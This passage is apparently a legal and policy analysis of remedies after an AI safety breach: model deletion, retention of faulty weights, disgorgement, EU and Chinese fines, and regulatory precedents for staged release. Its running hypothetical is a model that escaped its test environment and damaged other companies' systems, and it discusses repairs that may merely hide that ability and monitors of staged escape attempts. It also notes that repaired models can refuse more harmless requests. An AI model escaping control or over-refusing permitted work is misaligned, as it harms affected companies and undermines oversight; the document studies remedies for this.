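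Wilf-Townsend suggests milder orders than destroying a model, including further training and filters on what it can produce. The hypothetical developer has already done the further training. Wilf-Townsend warns that such measures often work only partially, so an authority would be right to test the repair before relying on it. If the repair holds, it is hard to see why a court would need to destroy the model.

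On this test, the developer should keep the repaired model, and the authority could justify deleting the faulty version once nobody needs it as evidence. But the developer made the repaired model by training the faulty one further, so an order to delete everything derived "in whole or in part" from the faulty version would destroy the repaired one too.

### Does the reasoning fit a repaired safety fault?

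In most of the FTC's cases, the model is a product of the company's wrongdoing. Everalbum developed its face-recognition models using people's photos without proper permission, and changing its privacy policy afterwards could not alter that. A safety fault, by contrast, is a defect in a model that the developer was entitled to build, so a repair that removes the defect also removes the main objection to the model.

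The Rite Aid settlement is the best argument on the other side. The alleged wrong was unfair use of face recognition, not unlawful data collection, as Lawfare notes in its summary of an interview with Christina Lee, who has written about which remedies suit which algorithmic harms. Mintz took the settlement as a sign that the FTC would order model deletion more often in AI cases. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide for courts and litigators dealing with harm from social media and AI chatbots, classifies data deletion and disgorgement as ways to prevent harm.

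So regulators can plausibly demand deletion because of what a model does. But Rite Aid had abandoned its system rather than repairing it, and it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition. It therefore lost much less by deleting the models than a developer would lose by deleting a repaired model that was its main product. The order also covered models derived from customers' photos, so the case was partly about data.

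Hutson and Winters (2024), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, take a much harder line. They argue that businesses that cause algorithmic harm should face the deletion of significant portions of their models, and they value strict, punitive enforcement. This would certainly get developers' attention, but it would also reduce their incentive to make a good repair, because the authority could destroy the repaired model anyway. An authority that deleted a safe model to deter other developers would also be punishing the model's developer, so it would have to provide all the safeguards that punishment requires.

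The FTC would also have a legal problem ordering deletion after a repair. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the law under which the FTC seeks injunctions does not let it recover money for past wrongs. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives that ruling because it prevents future use of the model. If a repair has made future use acceptable, the same argument counts against deletion.

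All of this assumes that the repair works. If it only hides an ability that later training could bring back, the model is still dangerous, and deleting it may be the only reliable way to prevent harm.

### Should the authority keep the faulty version?

The authority could release the repaired model and keep the old weights only if the repair changed them. Fable 5's repair added a classifier and left the weights unchanged, so keeping them would have meant keeping a copy of Anthropic's current product.

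If further training has changed the weights, the first reason to keep the old ones is that they may be needed as evidence. Investigators may need to find out why the model escaped, and the companies it damaged may sue. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the developer preserve the weights for such reasons, but none of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies what must be preserved when someone stops a system. To recreate the escape, investigators would also need the model's instructions, the tools it could use, its safeguards, and logs from the test environment.

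The faulty version is also useful for checking the repair, which may be a better reason to keep it. Suppose reviewers run the repaired model 1,000 times in a new test environment and it never tries to escape. If the old model never tries either, the environment doesn't provoke the fault, so the clean result is very weak evidence that the repair worked. If the old model tries in 50 of 1,000 runs, the evidence is much stronger. Assuming the runs are independent, a model that still tried 5% of the time would have almost no chance (0.95^1000) of producing 1,000 clean runs. The reviewers could be fairly confident that the rate in that environment had fallen from about 5% to at most about 0.3%.

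Preventing reuse is a poor reason for the authority to hold a copy of the old weights, because the developer can still run its own. The developer might well be tempted to, since a repaired model can refuse more harmless requests than the old one did. A ban on using the old weights addresses reuse directly.

Despite these benefits, every extra copy gives thieves another target, and theft of the faulty version may be more dangerous than theft of the repaired one. Government custody doesn't guarantee safety. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people. The authority could instead leave the weights with the developer, have it seal the old version on its own premises, and send reviewers there to test it. That would be better unless the authority suspected the developer of tampering with evidence.

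Weights are also trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed a company's pesticide data after promising confidentiality. On that reasoning, keeping weights locked away would probably not be a taking, but giving them to a reviewer who also worked for a competitor might be.

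A copy held for evidence or comparison should have an end date tied to that purpose, such as the end of the lawsuits or the outside review. Keeping it longer risks theft without benefiting the authority.

### Are model weights speech?

A developer could also object that a measure against its weights violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what an AI model produces is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what models may produce.

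Even if Barthold is right about a model's output, the weights only produce that output. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court protected computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it online because the ban targeted what the program did. A ban on running a model because it breaks into computers looks similar.

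A free-speech objection is stronger against some measures than others. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, criticised the Fable 5 order as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone speaks, because Anthropic needed the government's approval to operate the model. That was a serious objection to an order that took a popular model away from everyone. It is much weaker against a ban on one faulty version, since the developer and its customers can express whatever they like with the repaired one, and it does not apply to keeping a sealed copy as evidence, which restricts no speech.

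Destroying a model would raise the hardest question. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that taking a pornography dealer's entire stock, including lawful material, was not a prior restraint. But a jury had convicted him of crimes, which would not be true of a developer whose model escaped by accident.

If courts did treat weights as speech, the practical effect might be faster decisions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly, and prove that the film was unprotected. An authority bound by similar rules could not keep a repaired model offline indefinitely while it considered whether the repair was good enough.

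## Can revenue earned during the breach be taken after it ends?

Revenue earned during the breach can usually be taken after it ends, if some law gives an authority power over the money. Fixing the breach doesn't change what the developer did or earned, so a repair matters less for revenue than for compute or model weights. However, no American agency has a general power to take the profits from an AI safety breach, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model but not order it to give up its profits.

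### Fines, disgorgement, compensation and freezes

A *fine* is a punishment based on how serious the violation was, and often on the company's size, so it can be much larger than the company's gain. *Disgorgement* takes only the gain. *Compensation* covers what the victims lost, which may be a different amount. If the hypothetical developer made $60 million from a faulty feature that did $100 million of damage to other companies, disgorgement would take $60 million and compensation would be $100 million.

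A repair shouldn't hurt the developer's defence against claims for compensation. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, victims suing in federal court can't use a later repair to prove that the developer was negligent or that its product was defective.

A *temporary freeze* on revenue is the closest equivalent to holding chips. It keeps the money available until a court decides who should have it, so it should depend on whether the developer might spend or hide the money, not on whether the model is fixed. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges can't freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just to secure a future award of damages. Judges have more freedom to order a freeze when the government claims particular profits. For a large developer with a steady income, a bank guarantee would usually protect the government as well as a freeze.

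### Taking profits in the United States

Most of the law on disgorgement comes from cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the SEC began persuading judges in the 1970s to order disgorgement, although no statute mentioned it. In time, the agency often collected more than defendants had gained and sent the money to the Treasury.

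In *Kokesh* (2017), the Supreme Court held that disgorgement sought by the SEC was a penalty, so the agency had to sue within five years of the violation. Charles Kokesh, an investment adviser, had been ordered to pay $34.9 million, of which $29.9 million came from violations too old to meet that limit. Congress has since set a limit of five years for most SEC disgorgement claims and ten for deliberate violations. Profits can therefore become unrecoverable if an investigation takes too long, but not because the breach was fixed promptly.

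*Liu* (2020) limited the amount. The SEC could take only net profits, after legitimate expenses, and generally had to return them to the victims.

Ongkaruck Sripetch ran fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. He objected to paying more than $4.1 million, arguing that the SEC had not shown that any investor lost money. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC did not have to show this. Justice Gorsuch explained that a wrongdoer can profit without leaving his victim poorer, and that courts traditionally take away the gain in that situation.

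The decision was narrow (Campbell, Nowak and colleagues, *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*). It did not settle when the SEC may pay the money to the Treasury instead of to victims (Foley & Lardner, *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC*, 2026). Justice Thomas argued separately that defendants should now have a right to a jury in disgorgement cases under the newer statute (Regulatory Oversight, 2026). If the other justices agree with him, disgorgement will take longer to obtain.

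The SEC could use these cases against an AI developer only if the developer had broken securities law, for example by selling shares while lying about its safety record. The SEC would then sue for the profit from the lie, and the money would normally go to investors. The companies whose computers the model damaged would have to sue for their own losses.

The FTC seems a more natural choice because it protects consumers, but the 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management*, which also complicates model deletion, took away its quickest way to obtain money. The FTC lost a $1.27 billion award against a payday-lending business run by Scott Tucker, partly because the section it had used covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. A repair could matter under that wording, because a federal appeals court held in *Shire ViroPharma* (2019) that the FTC couldn't use the section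 for conduct that had ended years earlier unless a new violation was about to happen.

The FTC can still get refunds and damages for consumers by a slower route. It must first obtain an order in its own administrative proceedings, then sue and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can sue directly if the company broke one of its consumer-protection rules. The slower route might work against a developer that advertised safeguards it knew were broken, but not against one whose model escaped by accident.

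### How much would the developer have to give up?

Suppose Congress passed a law that let a court order disgorgement after an AI safety breach. The hypothetical developer's fault was in a feature that lets the model work for long periods without supervision. The company earned $600 million in the months of the breach, a quarter of it from this feature, and its costs were 60% of revenue:

$600 million × 25% = $150 million of revenue from the feature

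$150 million × (1 − 60%) = $60 million of net profit to disgorge

The developer and the government would probably dispute every number except the $600 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Calculation | Disgorgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million × 40% | $60 million |
| The feature earned 10% of revenue, not 25% | $60 million × 40% | $24 million |
| Customers would have paid half the money anyway | $75 million × 40% | $30 million |
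| The court deducts only running costs, at 40% of revenue | $150 million × 60% | $90 million |
| The court also deducts a share of training costs, bringing costs to 110% of revenue | $150 million × −10% | Nothing |

Many customers pay one subscription for a whole service, so the developer would have to estimate the feature's share of the income. It could base the estimate on how much time customers spent on each feature, how much computing each one used, or how many people subscribed after the feature appeared. These methods could give very different answers, and the developer would have most of the data.

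The developer can clearly deduct the cost of running the feature from the revenue. Training costs are harder to deal with, because the developer paid them before the breach and will go on using the model afterwards. A developer that is losing money overall could argue that it has no net profit, which is a serious weakness of disgorgement in an industry where companies spend heavily on the next model. The developer might also try to deduct what it spent on the repair, but that spending did not help to earn the revenue.

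The feature earned $60 million in profit, but the fault may not have caused all of it. Customers paid for a model that could work unsupervised, and would presumably have paid for a safe version too. The SEC accepted in *Sripetch* that it can take only profits causally connected to the violation. Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case*, an opinion article, advises defence lawyers to focus on that connection and on the profit calculation.

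A court could instead ask what the developer gained by being careless. If proper testing would have cost $5 million and delayed the feature by a month, and the $60 million came in evenly over three months, the developer saved $5 million and earned an extra month's profit of $20 million, for a total gain of $25 million. This is probably the fairest measure if the developer could have made the feature safe. Taking the full $60 million is easier to defend if the developer could not lawfully have offered the feature at all.

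The amount taken could depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. In securities cases, courts generally require the SEC to give a reasonable approximation of the profit, and the defendant must then show that the figure is wrong. Under that rule, a developer with poor records would bear the risk that the estimate is too high. The repair affects the calculation only by setting the last day on which the developer earned money from the fault.

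### Penalties and the right to a jury

An agency that only wants to punish doesn't need to calculate the profit, but it may need a jury. In *Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had imposed a $300,000 penalty on a hedge-fund manager in in-house proceedings. The Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment, which protects jury trials in many federal civil cases, entitled him to a jury.

The Court limited the effect of that ruling on 4 June 2026, the day it decided *Sripetch*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, had assessed penalties of roughly $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for mishandling customers' location data, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). (The FCC calls these penalties "forfeitures", although it doesn't take any particular property.) The Court upheld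 the FCC's penalty system by eight votes to one. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the justices treated the FCC's orders as statements of its views that did not settle the dispute or require the companies to pay right away.

According to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement*, a company that gets such an order can now either pay and appeal or refuse and wait for the Justice Department to sue. If it sued, the department would have to prove the whole case afresh, probably to a jury.

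The FCC doesn't regulate AI models, but Congress could give an AI agency the same procedure. The agency could investigate quickly and name an amount, and many developers would probably pay it to avoid a trial. A developer that refused would keep its money until the government won in court.

The decisions are less clear about whether an agency can impose a final penalty by itself. The daily penalties in the AI Kill Switch Act would require a hearing first. If the agency held that hearing and nobody could demand a new trial, a developer would rely on *Jarkesy* to claim a right to a jury. The government's best answer would be *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let an agency penalise employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury because Congress had created new safety duties. The Court distinguished that case in *Jarkesy*, which was about fraud, a wrong juries had judged for centuries.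 A duty to keep a model's shutdown mechanism working looks more like a workplace-safety rule than like fraud, so the government might well win.

California avoids this problem because its attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty under the state's AI safety law. The law's greater weakness is its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. After paying that for a single violation, the developer in the example could keep $59 million of the profit.

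### Fines under the EU's AI Act

*Article 101* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a breach that reasonable care could not have prevented should not lead to a fine.

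When setting a fine under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A repair should therefore reduce the fine indirectly, by shortening the infringement. The Commission must also take into account commitments made under Article 93 or in an approved code of practice. But Article 101 doesn't specify how much weight commitments carry, and it doesn't list repair as a separate reason for leniency. Article 99, which covers fines for other companies, does list cooperation and steps to reduce the harm. A developer of a general-purpose model could still argue that proportionality requires the same treatment.

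EU competition practice suggests the developer might get limited credit for ending the breach. Under the European Commission's guidelines, ending an infringement counts as mitigation if the company stopped as soon as the Commission intervened, unless the infringement was a secret cartel.

Repair also starts the European Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine. Under its procedural rules, the five years start again each time the Commission requests information, asks to test the model, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The total normally can't exceed ten years, not counting time in court, so a developer could fix a fault in 2027 and be fined for it in 2036.

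The ceiling could be lower than the profit, especially for a fast-growing company, because it depends on the preceding year's turnover. If the hypothetical developer had turnover of $2.4 billion that year, the ceiling would be $72 million, slightly more than the $60 million it made from the feature. If its turnover had been $800 million that year and had since tripled, the ceiling would be $24 million.

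A developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the developer wins after paying, it should get its money back with interest, as the court confirmed in 2024 in Commission v Deutsche Telekom. The interest largely makes up for the delay, which is another way holding money differs from holding chips.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's case against OpenAI shows how a regulator might treat a repair when it sets a fine. The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, fined the company €15 million about 18 months after letting ChatGPT return.

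Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) gives the reasoning. The Garante counted several of OpenAI's repairs in its favour, including a better privacy notice, age checks and limits on personal data in training. It gave no credit for the violations' short duration, from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023, because they had ended only when the Garante intervened. It also found that the violations had given OpenAI a competitive advantage and so a financial benefit, and counted this against the company. OpenAI denied gaining anything from them.

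The fine had three parts:

- €9 million for training models on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, for telling people too little about it, and for having no age checks;
- €320,000 for failing to notify the Garante of a data leak in March 2023;
- €5.68 million for not properly carrying out a public information campaign.

The Garante considered the failure to report the leak minor, partly because OpenAI had quickly taken the service offline and fixed the bug, which may have affected 440 Italian users. The campaign had been a condition of ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had given one newspaper an interview and bought full pages in two others, but had not agreed the contents with the Garante first. More than a third of the fine was therefore for an incomplete repair. The clearest lesson for a developer is that a company allowed to bring its product back on the promise of certain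 steps can still be fined heavily for carrying them out badly.

The whole fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. According to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, OpenAI called it "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. By that figure, taking all of OpenAI's Italian revenue from the period would have raised less than €1 million. A regulator may therefore prefer a fine when a product is popular but not yet earning much.

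OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended it on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which secured the state's money without OpenAI having to pay it yet. A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision imposing the fine and cancelled the guarantee.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under EU data-protection rules, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main base from 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened the case but before it imposed the fine. The Garante argued that it had kept only violations that were already complete by that date and had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court rejected this distinction and held that the Garante should have transferred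 the whole case, because it had not yet made its final decision when OpenAI acquired an EU base.

The annulment therefore has no bearing on whether repairing a breach should reduce the fine. The allegations remain open and will presumably go to the Irish authority, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The annulment does show that if an authority waits until after a repair to punish a company, it may lose the power to do so for an unrelated reason.

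### Confiscation and leniency in China

China's general law on administrative penalties, revised in 2021, allows larger confiscations and is more explicit about repair. Authorities that penalise a violation must order the offender to correct it and must confiscate the unlawful gains, except for money the offender has to refund. Those gains are the money obtained through the violation, unless more specific rules set another method. A Chinese authority could therefore start from the example's $150 million of revenue, whereas an American court following *Liu* would start from the $60 million of profit. The developer could deduct its costs only if a specific rule allowed it.

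Chinese authorities must not impose a penalty if a violation was minor, the offender corrected it promptly and it caused no harm. They may waive the penalty for a first violation that caused only slight harm and was promptly corrected. An offender that removes or reduces the harm on its own initiative must get a lighter or reduced penalty. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, refer to these rules.

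The law lists confiscation as a penalty, so a developer that qualified for a full waiver would presumably keep its revenue and avoid a fine. The hypothetical developer would probably not qualify, because its model damaged other companies' systems. A prompt repair could still reduce its fine, but it is less clear that it could reduce the confiscation, since the repair would not change how much money the developer had received.

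## What have other regulators required before lifting a restriction?

Regulators in other industries have usually required more than repairing the original fault. Where they blamed how a company was run, they also wanted a written plan, outside checks, and evidence that the improvement would last. Two of the six restrictions below ended through negotiation instead. None of the six involved AI, so they can only suggest what an AI regulator might ask for.

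### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had opened millions of fraudulent accounts in its customers' names, and regulators found other abuses. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a supervisor of large banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

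The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set out four steps for getting the cap lifted:

1. The bank had to submit plans within 60 days for better oversight by its board and better control of its risks.
2. The Fed had to accept those plans in writing.
3. The bank had to carry out the plans and complete an independent review to the Fed's satisfaction.
4. The Fed had to confirm in writing that the bank had met all the conditions.

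Wells Fargo arranged the review, but the Fed had to approve the reviewer and the scope of the work. The order also required a second independent review, once the changes had become part of the bank's normal operations, to assess whether they worked and would last. The bank needed this second review to end the rest of the order, but not to have the cap lifted. If the Fed found the bank's progress unsatisfactory, it could add restrictions.

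The bank therefore knew the sequence of steps from the start, but not how good its plans had to be, because the order required only that the Fed find them "acceptable".

Wells Fargo's executives told investors they expected to finish the work by the end of 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the House Financial Services Committee's Democratic staff that the committee had not formally adopted, quotes Fed letters that show why the bank missed that date. In May 2018 Fed staff called the bank's first plans too "materially incomplete" to evaluate. On 11 March 2019 they rejected the revised plans, which had unrealistic timetables and errors about what the bank had finished.

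The next day the bank's chief executive, Tim Sloan, told Congress that the bank had already improved its board oversight as the Fed wanted. The Fed kept the cap in place for more than six years after that.

The bank submitted another plan in 2020, under a new chief executive, and the Fed had reportedly accepted it by February 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that by then the full Federal Reserve Board would also have to approve lifting the restriction, although the 2018 order doesn't mention a Board vote. Senator Warren later argued that the bank's recent misconduct made it inappropriate even to hold a vote.

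The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after considering the outside reviews and assessing the bank's controls itself. It left the rest of the order in place for another nine months. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order because the bank had completed both reviews and met the remaining conditions.

### Boeing's production cap

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four key bolts were missing, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded 171 aircraft and later found several apparent failures to follow quality-control requirements in Boeing's factory.

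Initial inspections of Boeing's 737-9 MAX took about four to eight hours per plane, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), and within weeks the agency had approved a way for the planes to return to service. But the FAA refused to let Boeing increase 737 MAX production beyond 38 a month until the agency was "satisfied that the quality control issues uncovered during this process are resolved".

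The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan. Boeing presented it on 30 May 2024, with changes to training, work instructions, supplier oversight and internal audits. According to the FAA (2024), Boeing also had to report the results of the steps it had already completed and explain how it would monitor them. Senior FAA officials then met Boeing every week to review its performance figures. The agency had considered using an outside reviewer, but its own inspectors and experts did most of the checks it described publicly.

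The release criteria became more specific over time. AirInsight, a trade publication, reports that Boeing and the FAA agreed on six quality indicators and checked them every month. Boeing had to keep the indicators at an acceptable level for a set number of months before it could build faster. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported that the FAA raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, more than 16 months after Boeing presented its plan.

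The next increase, to 47 a month, came in May 2026, after Boeing tested its production system at that rate and then went through a final FAA review, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expected further increases of five aircraft a month, about six months apart. AviationPros reports that the FAA had lifted the cap in October 2025, but The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* still described a cap of 42 in May.

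The FAA returned another power to Boeing even more gradually. After the fatal 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that confirm each new aircraft is safe to fly. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternating weeks with the agency (FAA (2025)). In July, Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the FAA had restored the authority after an eight-month review. In November, Boeing still needed to pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower (2026)).

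### The Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure coolant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, that it could not restart the reactor without approval.

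FirstEnergy fixed the hole by buying an unused lid from an abandoned plant in Michigan. But staff had missed or tolerated signs of the leak for years, and the company's own investigation found that managers had put production ahead of safety. The NRC's August 2002 restart checklist therefore also covered the cause of the damage, other safety equipment, the company's safety programmes, and the performance of its staff and management.

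FirstEnergy formally asked to restart in November 2003. NRC inspectors visited the following month, found continuing weaknesses in how staff ran the plant, and came back to check. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, about three and a half months after the request and two years after workers found the hole.

The approval came with an order for independent assessments every year for five years, including one of the plant's safety culture. A special NRC panel continued to oversee the plant until 2005.

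### Seized food and drugs

US food and drug law lets courts return seized goods on certain conditions. Under section 334 of title 21 of the US Code, the government can ask a court to condemn food, drugs and other goods for reasons such as contamination or wrong labelling. The court may then return the goods if the owner pays the costs of the case and posts a bond, a financial guarantee against selling them illegally. The owner must then destroy the goods or bring them into compliance under an official's supervision, and pay for that supervision.

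The owner gets the goods back before repairing them, but can't sell them until the repair is complete. This works well for a warehouse of mislabelled jars, because an official can watch someone relabel the jars and then check the labels.

### Two negotiated endings

ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally sent American technology to Iran. The Commerce Department suspended a seven-year ban on ZTE's access to American exports, on condition that the company committed no further violations. ZTE then falsely told the department that it had disciplined the employees involved, when it had paid many of them full bonuses. In April 2018 the department activated the ban. ZTE depended on American chips and soon halted its main operations.

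ZTE said within days that it had begun to correct the problem, but the ban ended 12 weeks later for other reasons. President Trump intervened and publicly linked the case to trade talks with China and to his relationship with President Xi. Under a new agreement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and had to replace its board and senior managers and pay for a compliance team, chosen by the department, for ten years. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, once ZTE had put another $400 million in escrow, as the agreement required.

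The terms were demanding, but ZTE didn't have to show that its new controls worked before it got American technology back. The department would find out afterwards whether they did, with the escrow money and a new suspended ten-year ban as security.

The other negotiated case is a trade dispute. The European Union had banned beef from cattle treated with certain hormones, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that the ban was not based on a proper risk assessment. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate with tariffs on up to $116.8 million of European trade a year. The EU replaced its ban in 2003, said the new version complied, and demanded an end to the tariffs, but the United States disagreed and kept them.

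WTO rules require retaliation to be temporary and to stop once the violation has been removed, but they don't specify who decides that it has. In its 2008 *Continued Suspension* ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU could not end the retaliatory tariffs against it simply by declaring that it now complied. WTO proceedings had to establish compliance, and either side could start them. The EU would have to describe its new measure clearly and explain how it corrected the original violation. If nobody rebutted the explanation, the EU should win.

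This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, because the party that broke the rules knows most about its own repair. It should present its evidence first, but it doesn't have to disprove every conceivable doubt. The Appellate Body could not decide whether the new ban complied, and nobody ever did. The EU kept the ban, but in 2009 the two sides agreed that it would import more hormone-free beef, and the United States removed the last of the tariffs in 2011.

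### The six cases compared

| Case | What release required | Who verified | Time from first claimed repair to release | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, growth cap | Accepted plans, carried out and independently reviewed | Outside reviewers and the Fed | Over 6 years | The rest of the order, for 9 months |
| Boeing, production cap | A plan; later, six indicators at an acceptable level for a set number of months | FAA inspectors | Over 16 months to the first increase | FAA reviews of further increases |
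| Davis-Besse, shutdown | A checklist covering equipment, programmes and people | NRC inspectors and a special panel | About 3½ months | Yearly independent assessments for 5 years |
| Seized food and drugs | Costs and a bond; goods brought into compliance before sale | A government official | No fixed time | The bond's ban on illegal sale |
| ZTE, export ban | A fine, escrow and new management (negotiated) | Commerce Department | 12 weeks | A compliance team and a suspended ban, for 10 years |
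| WTO hormones dispute, tariffs | Removal of the violation, another remedy or a settlement; a settlement ended it | Nobody decided | Over 7 years | The EU's ban and a beef import quota |

The times are only roughly comparable because the companies claimed different kinds of progress. For example, Sloan said it had finished one part of the work, while Boeing presented a plan it had mostly yet to carry out.

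### What a developer could be asked to show

The Fed, the FAA and the NRC all first required a written account of what had gone wrong and how the company would fix it. An authority could ask the hypothetical developer to trace each step of its model's escape to a cause, name a repair for each cause, and state which test result would show that the repair had failed. It could then count the steps that remain unexplained and the repairs that are overdue. It should reject anything vaguer, such as the "plan for a plan" that an official at another of Wells Fargo's regulators complained the bank often submitted.

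*Independent verification* depends on what the reviewers can see. Under earlier orders from 2016, Wells Fargo had to let the consultancy Grant Thornton review its sales practices. The bank withheld board minutes, some of the chief executive's emails and other documents, claiming legal privilege. According to House Financial Services Committee staff, a regulator later understood Grant Thornton to have said that the missing documents made no difference. A Grant Thornton representative replied that "we do not know what we do not know".

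An AI authority could avoid this by approving the reviewers and their access in advance, as the Fed did with the scope of its reviews, and by publishing a list of anything the developer refused to provide. The reviewers could report how many of their original attacks still work after the repair, how many new ones succeed, and how many serious weaknesses remain unfixed. A second review a few months later would show whether the developer has let its safeguards lapse.

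The authority would also want a period of good performance. Boeing's monthly indicators are the best model here, and an AI version might include:

- unauthorised connections to outside systems, per million hours of agent activity;
- the share of staged escape attempts that the developer's monitoring catches, and how long a person takes to respond;
- the share of test environments that pass an outside inspection before anyone uses them.

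The first indicator can't be interpreted without the second, because a developer that monitors less will also find fewer unauthorised connections. The authority should set the length of the period in hours of activity rather than months. Boeing was still building dozens of aircraft a month, so each month produced new evidence about its factory, but a developer that hardly runs its agents will have few unauthorised connections in a month however bad its controls are. Even a long record without problems has the same limits as a test that finds none.

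### Releasing assets in stages

Staged release lets an authority see how a company performs at one level before allowing the next. It also lets the company use the asset if that is necessary to prove the repair. FirstEnergy looked for leaks by heating and pressurising its plant without starting the reactor. The owner of badly labelled food needs the food to relabel it. The hypothetical developer can't show that its model has stopped escaping without chips to run it on.

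Suppose the authority returns 1,000 of the 10,000 chips at once, for supervised tests of the repair. It returns another 4,000 after a month if the tests go well, and the remaining 5,000 two months later. It would hold 9,000 chips for one month and 5,000 for two, or 19,000 chip-months in total. At $2 per chip-hour, or $1,440 per chip-month, the lost computing would be worth:

19,000 × $1,440 = $27.4 million.

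Holding all the chips for the same three months would cost $43.2 million, and the authority would learn much less.

The authority could gradually relax limits on what the model may do, rather than on the number of chips. This is sometimes better because a single copy of a model can escape from a small cluster. The authority might first allow tests with no route to the internet, then use by a short list of customers with a person approving risky actions, and finally long unsupervised tasks for the public. Each step would need its own threshold. For example, the model might have to complete 100,000 hours of supervised work without an unauthorised connection before it could work unsupervised.

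A regulator could also adapt the FAA's alternating weeks. The developer could approve a randomly chosen half of its high-risk test environments while outside inspectors approved the other half. If later checks found more faults in the developer's half, the developer would not be ready to approve environments alone.

### What happens after a relapse

Several of these regulators arranged in advance what they could do if the company failed again. The Fed could impose further restrictions on Wells Fargo, the owner of seized food risks losing its bond, and ZTE faced a suspended ban. The suspended ban in ZTE's first agreement let the Commerce Department act as soon as it learned of the company's false statements, without proving a new export offence. But the ban threatened to destroy ZTE, and the government lifted it within three months. A company may not take a penalty like that seriously the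 next time.

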